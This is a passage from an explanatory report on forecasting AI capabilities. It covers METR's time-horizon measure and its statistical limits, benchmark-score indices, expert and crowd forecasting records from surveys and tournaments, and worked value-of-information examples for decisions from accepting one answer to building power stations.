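Ho and colleagues tested the method on past data by forecasting as if it were September 2024. The forecast for the following year was slightly too low because reasoning models arrived just then. When they let the trend's slope change once, the best fit had progress speeding up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in about April 2024. Extending the faster rate would raise the 2028 forecast to about 4.7. But the evidence for a change is weak, since the same procedure found accelerations in 38% of simulated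 histories that contained none.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has come closest to checking the 2028 forecast against later data. It examined progress at Anthropic using AECI, the company's own capability index. The index has risen almost twice as fast since October 2025, when the forecast begins, as it did before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). If the whole field had sped up that much, it would reach 4.4 units in the first half of 2027. One company's results can't establish that it has, and METR's broader estimate of the acceleration ranges from about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Still, the forecast so far looks more likely to be too low than too high.

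### The time horizon, worked through

METR measures difficulty in human time instead. Software engineers attempt each task, usually about four times in all, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. AI systems then try the same tasks. For each system, METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success p to the human time t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The time horizon h is the value of t at which p is 50%. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) also gives the horizon for any other success rate:

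horizon at success rate p = h (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

Here b measures the steepness of the same curve and equals β divided by ln 2. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Putting both into the formula gives b ≈ 0.815, which is enough to draw the whole curve.

| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
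| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 30 hours | 11% |

The curve falls slowly, so although GPT-5 completes some tasks that take a person several days, a user who wanted 99% reliability would have to limit it to tasks that take a person about half a minute. In a note on limitations, METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of human labour that a system can replace. This differs from how long the system can work alone, because AI systems usually finish tasks much faster than people.

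### What the horizon leaves out about a single task

A 50% success rate at a given task length could mean that the system has a 50% chance of solving each task of that length, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the second is closer to the truth. When a system tried a task several times, its attempts either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If each attempt had succeeded independently with the probability given by the fitted curve, the figure would have been about 60%.

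Someone who forecasts GPT-5's success on a two-hour task from the model's time horizon alone will say 50%, which is no better than an uninformed guess. One trial run would usually show whether the model can do the task. The forecaster lacks information about the task that its length conveys poorly. An assessor that looks at what the task demands could in principle do much better.

Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

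### The record since 2025

METR introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best public models had a horizon of about an hour. It reported that the horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers can be checked.

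Going from 1 hour to 27 hours in 20 months means doubling every 4.2 months. This is a little slower than doubling every 3.6 months, perhaps because the two figures come from different sets of tasks. The table shows what a forecaster would have predicted from the March 2025 figure using three doubling times, and what each implies for the coming year.

| Doubling time | November 2026, starting from 1 hour in March 2025 | November 2027, starting from 27 hours in November 2026 |
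|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 hours | 89 hours |
| 4 months | 32 hours | 216 hours |
| 3.6 months | 47 hours | 272 hours |

The forecast from the 7-month trend was too low by a factor of almost four. But METR's 2025 paper also reported a possible speed-up in 2024, to a doubling time of about 4 months, and extrapolating from that would have given a good forecast. The choice between using six years of data and using little more than one affected the forecast more than anything else in the calculation.

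Forecasts based on the trend also turned out too low or only just high enough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, reviews her prediction from January 2026. The best horizon was then about 5 hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She allowed for faster progress and predicted 24 hours, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40. By March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she concluded that her forecast was much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, so she may have overcorrected based on one noisy estimate. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, included a scenario in which doubling slowed to every 7 months by the end of the year, but there is no sign of that yet.

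Past data also don't determine the shape of the curve. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes that matched the results equally well. If growth is steadily exponential, AI would reach tasks that take a person 125 years at some point between mid-2031 and late 2033. If the growth rate itself increases, the range is mid-2028 to early 2032. Both forecasts are for tasks thousands of times longer than any in the test.

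### Software tasks and other work

METR's main tasks are software jobs that a program can score. Reinforcement learning works best on this kind of task, so progress there may be unusually fast. METR has responded by adding more open-ended work, with mixed results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In some fields, a time horizon might not mean much. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies of video understanding and of a broad range of economically relevant tasks in which the time people needed for a task hardly predicted whether AI would succeed at it.

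*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) presents a stronger challenge, using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. It converts index scores into time horizons at 80% success and compares them with the horizons those companies found in their internal work. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

Part of this gap may come from the 80% threshold. Moss estimates that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because METR's model ignores how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If Naam's converted figures contain the same error, that explains a large part of the gap. Critics have also told Naam that some real requests are impossible, whereas a test designer can remove impossible tasks. If 15% of requests are impossible, a system has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On GPT-5's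 curve, that would shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of more than five. If 19% were impossible, the factor would be about 40, and at 20% no system could reach the threshold at any length.

These explanations don't account for Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend implies. A fixed share of impossible requests shortens every horizon by the same factor as long as the curve keeps its shape, so it doesn't change the doubling time. Four months at one company is a short record, but if the difference persists, METR's doubling time will be a poor guide to everyday work even if forecasters adjust the starting point.

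### Few long tasks, and a test near its ceiling

The set of tasks that METR used for most of 2026 had few long ones. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of those and estimated the rest. By February, METR (2026) was describing the set as nearly saturated in a progress report. When a system solves almost every task, there are few failures to fit the curve to, so the estimate of its time horizon is imprecise. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is equivalent to 13 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling.

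In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a co-author of METR's 2025 paper explained that the team had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. The better defence is that many errors affect the level of the horizon but not its growth rate. If every human completion time were recorded as twice its true value, every horizon would also be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would still be right.

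ErnestScribbler (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace, an error that large would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

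The growth estimate could be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical engineer. Recent horizons would be too low, and the true doubling time would be even shorter than estimated. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this and asked METR for it. The new tasks added in November reduce the saturation, but Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not keep rising with human time in the same way beyond the old range. If it levelled off, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, horizons would rise sharply without a matching gain in ability.

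### When the test changes

In January 2026 METR also changed its test, moving from 170 tasks to 228 and adopting new testing software. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while its estimate for the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. The gap between the same two models therefore grew from 4.7 doublings to 5.9. Since OpenAI released them 29 months apart, the implied doubling time fell from 6.2 months to 4.9.

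The change shortened the doubling time across all models since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR replied that the new figure lies within the old confidence interval and that the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. The second point is less reassuring than it sounds, because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models. METR also acknowledges that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and therefore a slightly different trend. Separately, METR corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

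Changes in the test could therefore explain some of the drop in doubling time from 7 months in 2025 to 3.6 months in November 2026. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because the old tasks already gave a doubling time of 109 days, or about 3.6 months, for models released since 2024.

### A trend without a cause, and the August 2026 audit

Neither method uses release dates to estimate capability, so the steady growth is a finding rather than an assumption. But a line through past results doesn't show why progress happened or how long it will last. Ho and colleagues point out that growth in computing power could slow, or that AI could speed up AI research, and their forecast allows for neither. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard it is to identify causes even from inside a company. METR thinks AI probably drove much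 of the acceleration but found no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't check this judgment because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A forecaster could try to do better by relating capability to training compute, as scaling laws do for single developers. Costa (2026) set out to build such a forecast in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, but audited the public data instead. The audit covers 62 selected systems up to 12 August 2026, 27 of them closed and 35 with downloadable weights.

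| | Closed systems | Open-weight systems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems in the audit | 27 | 35 | 62 |
| With an estimate of training compute | 8 | 35 | 43 |
| With a METR time horizon | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| With both | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Seven systems are far too few to separate the effect of computing power from the effects of better algorithms, better data and longer reasoning. The data are also getting sparser, because none of the closed systems from 2026 has a compute estimate. Replacing the missing estimates with averages would be misleading, because companies choose what to disclose.

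Costa also found that 52 of 71 quantitative results (73%) came from METR's programme. These 52 results share tasks and methods, so an error in either would affect them all. However, the 73% figure probably overstates METR's share. The number of METR results is exactly twice the number of systems with a horizon, which suggests that Costa counted each system's 50% and 80% horizons separately, although both come from one fitted curve. Counting each system once would lower the share to 26 of 45 (58%).

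Costa's audit also compared seven systems' results on METR's two test versions. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. That matches the change in METR's own trend, since 165 days divided by 1.2 is close to 131. But a comparison of seven systems can reliably detect only a difference of about 25% or larger. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems tested on both versions, assuming the same noise and spread of scores. If METR or anyone else replacing a test deliberately ran that many systems on both versions, forecasters would know how much of an acceleration came from the new test.

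Costa does not rule out forecasting, but a dated forecast has to specify the version of the test, and its error range should allow for the next version being different. None of the doubling times above includes that allowance.

### From the field back to one benchmark

The index formula can also turn a forecast of capability into a forecast of a benchmark score. For example, on an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 3.2 and a slope of 3, the best model in October 2025, with a capability of 2.65, would have scored 16%. If capability grows by 0.55 units over the next year, the forecast score rises to 50%. Uncertainty in the growth rate gives a fairly narrow range of 43% to 59%. But if the benchmark's true difficulty is 2.9, the score will be 71%. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because most models still score near zero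 on them. If so, forecasts for new benchmarks will tend to be too low.

The method is more useful for benchmarks with many results. The formula explained 71% of the variation in scores, on average, for benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% for those with more than 40. Ho and colleagues had used these scores to fit the formula, so real forecasts would do worse. The errors also reflect models' specialities. On SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues suggest that extending a benchmark's own trend may work better when the benchmark depends on such a speciality.

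These indices do not work at the level of single tasks. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Epoch index to 48 research tasks in computer science, with one run per task for each of 12 agents. The adapted index could distinguish agents that were far apart on the scale, but its difficulty estimates were too uncertain to rank individual tasks.

A company can't get a starting level or a dependable growth rate for a new kind of work from the field's trend. It can measure both by running each new generation of systems on a fixed set of its own tasks. After three or four generations, it can see whether its results rise as fast as the index. If they do, the field's trend gives a reasonable forecast for the next year. If they lag, as OpenAI's internal horizon did, the company's own slower trend is the better one to extend.

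## Expert and crowd forecasts of AI years ahead

Researchers have no series of past measurements from which to project when machines will be able to do most jobs, so they have to ask people for dates and probabilities. The same people also answer narrower questions, such as what next year's best score on a benchmark will be. Their record on those questions is the main evidence of how far to trust their broader forecasts.

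### Surveys, tournaments and platforms

A survey asks a large sample of researchers for forecasts, usually once and with no reward for accuracy. A tournament asks fewer people, may have them debate one another, and scores their forecasts once the outcomes are known. Many tournaments include *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) applies the term to people who finished in the top 2% in a year of a US intelligence research agency's forecasting tournament, or who did very well on the public site Good Judgment Open. Most of them qualified by forecasting geopolitical events.

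Platforms such as Metaculus let anyone enter a probability and revise it later, and they publish a combined forecast. In prediction markets, prices serve as the combined forecast. *The knowability of the future*, a study of about a million resolved market contracts, found the prices well calibrated overall, though EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) notes systematic errors in some high-stakes areas. AI may be harder to forecast than most subjects. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander cites a comparison of Metaculus forecasts with a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before. Metaculus beat the formula on 56 AI questions, but its margin was only about 70% as large as on all 1,373 questions, perhaps because those particular AI questions were more difficult.

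### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals in 2016 (352 respondents), 2022 (738) and 2023 (2,778). About one in five of those invited to the first two surveys replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the two later surveys. The main question asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

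Two other surveys asked similar questions. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports one from 2012–13, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports one from 2019. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), on the first AI Impacts survey, explains that its definition was deliberately stricter than the one in the 2012–13 survey.

| Survey | What machines must be able to do | Year with a 50% chance | Years ahead |
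|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040–2050 | About 27–38 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | 45 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | Every or almost every task humans do now | 2060 | 41 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Same as 2016 | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Same as 2016 | 2047 | 24 |

These dates don't show how widely the respondents disagreed. Researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia, for example, expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with one from North America. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Each date is the year in which the average reaches 50%, which can be a year that few respondents would have named.

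How the question is asked affects the forecast as much as who answers it. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In 2023, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance after 17 years and the second group's after 34.

A different set of respondents predicted that machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people in 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should not be much later. The questions also differed in that only the one about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues, and the one about occupations followed questions on particular jobs such as surgeon and truck driver. But a gap of 69 years suggests that many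 respondents had no settled view and worked one out from the wording.

### Milestones that have come due

The surveys also asked about narrower milestones, such as writing a good high-school history essay. When Alexander scored the 2016 forecasts in 2023, six milestones had arrived earlier than the median forecast and about as many were late. The essay milestone arrived in 2023, the year forecast.

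The 2022 survey repeated the questions, and its forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones had arrived by the time Alexander checked, all earlier than forecast, and respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. Some had happened before the survey. Five more arrived with ChatGPT about three months after the survey closed, though respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years. The order in which respondents expected the milestones also correlated only weakly with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2).

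Alexander's explanation is that people pick a delay that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, regardless of the current year. All the dates would have moved six years later between the two surveys if everyone did this, and not at all if everyone kept to a fixed date. The median shift was three years. This habit can look like foresight when progress happens to match the usual delay, as it did after 2016. But the dates for high-level machine intelligence do not fit the pattern. They barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier.

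### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the results that AI systems achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
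|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results were not independent, because faster progress in language models than people expected would produce all of them. The forecasters therefore made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones, and the table is weaker evidence about their general skill than it looks. Multiplying the probabilities they gave the four results, which would be correct only if the results were independent, gives a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen for the superforecasters and about one in 500 for the experts.

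Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public. Typical individuals still did worse than two simple rules, forecasting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, for which such rules work well.

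Participants overestimated progress in two other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. A general reluctance to forecast change therefore does not explain the AI results, though anchoring on slow past progress may.

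### Forecasts for 2025

A group that expected fast progress forecast benchmark results better. In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people, mostly early in their careers, forecast the values of several measures of AI progress at the end of 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

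| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
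| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

FrontierMath was easier to forecast than it appears from the table. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score to 24% while the survey was open, so people who answered late had a much smaller increase left to predict. Forecasts of events outside the laboratory were worse. Part of the error in the revenue forecasts came from an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the right one, forecasters who expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

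Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. Their median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and all three ratings rose. These medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three questions are too few to judge the forecasters. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that forecast could not be scored.

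The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the forecast for 2030, soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. The best models had been solving one each, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The 14% forecast meant about two problems, and a difference of three can be partly luck on a test that small.

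### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra ranked third among the 421 forecasters for 2025, so her next forecast shows what a skilled person can do over a single year. In January 2026, she predicted that METR's time horizon would rise from about 5 hours to 24 hours by December.

Cotra's forecast implied that the horizon would double about every five months and reach roughly 6 hours in February. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month was 12 hours. In her March correction, *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence), she gives more weight to individual results than to the 12-hour estimate, which she considers too imprecise to take literally. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least once, and four of them reliably. AI agents had also produced a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months.

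She also had a theoretical reason to expect acceleration. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, but a project that takes months is largely a collection of shorter jobs. An agent that can reliably do 80 hours of work might therefore be able to keep going on much larger projects, with other agents dividing up the work. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

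METR's November figure of 27 hours was close to the January forecast that Cotra had given up, but it came from new and harder tasks. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the February estimate of 12 hours would have grown to about 75 hours by November, so the February estimate was probably too high or the new tasks are harder than earlier tasks of the same length. Cotra's forecast looked badly wrong after one month and nearly right after ten, but nobody knew how much of the change came from the AI systems and how much from the test.

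LEAP participants had a similar experience with the 80% horizon, which was 1.5 hours when their survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert expected the horizon to reach 8 hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 2028. The experts were predicting a marked slowdown, since even at METR's old long-run rate of one doubling every 7 months, the horizon would reach 8 hours in September 2027.

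### Mathematics in 2026

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts for the chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve another. The median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter at 10% or less.

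The first solution came a year after the survey. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion (*OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Scientific American). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof by computer the next day.

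Many of the sceptics in LEAP's survey had argued from the historical rate of one solution in 25 years. That rate gives a 9% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The first two figures nearly match the experts' medians, so the typical expert expected AI to solve these problems over the next five years about as often as people had. This is the clearest case in the record of anchoring on a slow period. Although events with a 10% chance sometimes happen, bad luck is a weak explanation here, because two solutions came within eleven weeks and forecasts had already missed on benchmarks.

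The crowd on Metaculus was also far off. Its predicted date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s in July and about 2035 just before the announcement, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz adds that many users rarely update their entries, so the crowd probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035. Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window. After the proof, the market price for someone settling P versus NP, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, before 2028 jumped from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz considers that an overreaction, though he thinks 5% had been too low.

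The AI Impacts respondents were even further off on mathematics. Their median forecast for when AI would prove theorems worthy of a top journal was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey. The results of 2026 came 40 years before the first date and 11 years before the second, so the 2016 survey no longer looks as well balanced as it did to Alexander in 2023.

Small differences in what counts as success also produced very different forecasts. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* did not require AI to be involved, and it stood at 58% in early 2025. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its median date in mid-2026 was December 2035, based on only 17 forecasters. Reading that date as the crowd's view of AI's mathematical ability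 would be misleading, because it also includes time for journal publication and for AI to stop needing human collaborators.

### The medians of 2050 and 2047

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panel when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

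Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century. Participants first gave the probability that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median was 80% in both groups. They then gave a date assuming this happens. For experts, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. Their conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, so the overall chance passes 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate answers, but the unconditional forecast is clearly later than the headline date.

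These dates are no earlier than the 2047 forecast from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which is odd because that survey covered every task, including physical ones, and AI has since improved faster than most forecasters expected. Though the LEAP question adds conditions on cost, commercial availability and the panel's agreement, the comparison suggests that the choice of question and participants can affect forecasts more than nearly three years of news about AI.

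### Forecasts of five years or more

Hardly any forecasts of this length have come due. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes one of the oldest, a 1972 poll at a lecture series in London. Most participants thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away. They were right, since no machine could do everything people can in 2022, but their forecast gave only a minimum and would have been just as correct if the actual wait were 60 or 600 years.

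Long-range AI forecasts can't be checked yet, and forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions has so far been little help in choosing among them. In the 2022 tournament, there was no meaningful correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and AI experts put it at 3%, yet the two groups were about equally accurate on the short-range questions. In the survey for 2025, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

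One possible reason, according to Epoch AI, is that two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree on how much those scores have to do with replacing human workers. A good record of forecasting benchmarks doesn't settle that disagreement. Moving the long-range dates earlier by a fixed number of years wouldn't reliably correct them either, because forecasters expected benchmark scores and revenue to rise more slowly than they did, but expected public concern to rise faster than it did.

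The size of a revision gives a rough lower limit on the error. Grace and colleagues' date for every task moved 13 years in 14 months, and their date for every occupation moved 48 years, so at least one forecast in each pair was far off. Specialists also revise their forecasts quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, partly because METR had changed its test. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks named forecasters, who mostly moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. They seem to base their dates on the pace of the latest models, much as the sceptics about mathematics relied on the pace of the past 25 years.

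The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030, but the results may not strongly favour either group. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he hasn't, the superforecasters will have given the correct outcome 99% and the experts 91%, a ratio of only 1.09 to 1. If he has, the ratio will be 9 to 1 in the experts' favour. A surprise would therefore be strong evidence about which group to believe, but an uneventful 2030 would do little to settle their disagreement about 2050.

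## Which decisions each level of forecast can improve

Even an accurate forecast is worth nothing to somebody who would have made the same choice without it. Decision theorists therefore measure a forecast by the *value of information*:

Value of a forecast = expected payoff of the best choice with it − expected payoff of the best choice without it

### A tool that may become obsolete

Suppose a company can buy a software tool for 4. There is a 50% chance that new AI models will make the tool obsolete within a year, and then it will be worth nothing. Otherwise it will be worth 10. Buying brings 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1 on average and not buying brings 0, so without a forecast the company buys.

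Suppose a forecaster predicts whether the tool will last, and is right 80% of the time whether or not it does. Half of the forecasts will be favourable, and buying after one of those brings an average of 0.8 × 10 − 4 = 4. After an unfavourable forecast, buying would bring an average of 0.2 × 10 − 4 = −2, so the company doesn't buy and gets 0. The forecast raises the average payoff from 1 to 2, so it is worth 1, while a perfect forecast would be worth 2.

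A forecast that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing to the company because it never improves the decision. After an unfavourable forecast, the tool still has a 40% chance of lasting. At those odds, the expected gain from buying it is exactly 0, so the company has no reason to change its plan.

The result depends on the terms of the purchase as well as on the forecaster.

| Terms | Payoff without a forecast | Value if right 60% of the time | Value if right 80% of the time |
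|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Costs 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Costs 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Costs 4, with a refund of 2 if obsolete | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |

At a price of 5, the company has no clear preference about buying the tool, so even a weak forecast helps. At a price of 2, the tool is cheap enough that the company should buy it even after an unfavourable forecast. The refund lowers the cost of a mistake, so the forecast can save the company less money.

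Trusting a bad forecast can be worse than having none. If the company believes a forecaster is right 80% of the time when the forecasts are no better than a coin toss, it will buy half the time and earn 0.5 on average, 0.5 less than it would have earned without the forecaster. It takes about 50 outcomes to tell reliably whether a forecaster is right 80% or 60% of the time. The operator of a busy chatbot can collect that many in an hour, but a forecaster who makes one such prediction a year would need about 50 years.

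### From one answer to a power station

The table applies this to decisions at different levels. The times are rough.

| Decision | Who decides | Forecast they need | When the outcome appears | How often the choice recurs | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept one answer | User or operator | Chance of success on this request | Minutes to days, if someone checks | Up to thousands of times a day | Usually small, sometimes serious |
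| Choose a model for a job | Engineers or buyers | Success rate on their own tasks | Days to weeks | Every few months | Some weeks of poor results |
| Plan a training run | AI developer | Loss and test scores of the planned model | Weeks to months | A few times a year | Much of the run's budget |
| Design a product for future models | Software company | What models can do at launch, and their price | 6 to 18 months | About once a year | A wasted project |
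| Buy computing power | AI developer or cloud company | Demand several years ahead | 2 to 5 years | About once a year | Idle hardware or lost customers |
| Set a threshold in law | Legislature | Which measure will keep tracking danger | Several years | Every few years | Missed dangers or needless burdens |
| Change what schools teach | Education ministry | Which skills people will need as adults | 10 years or more | About once a decade | Poor preparation for many students |
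| Build power stations and lines | Energy companies and regulators | Electricity demand over decades | 5 years or more | Continually, but each one lasts for decades | Shortages or unused plants |

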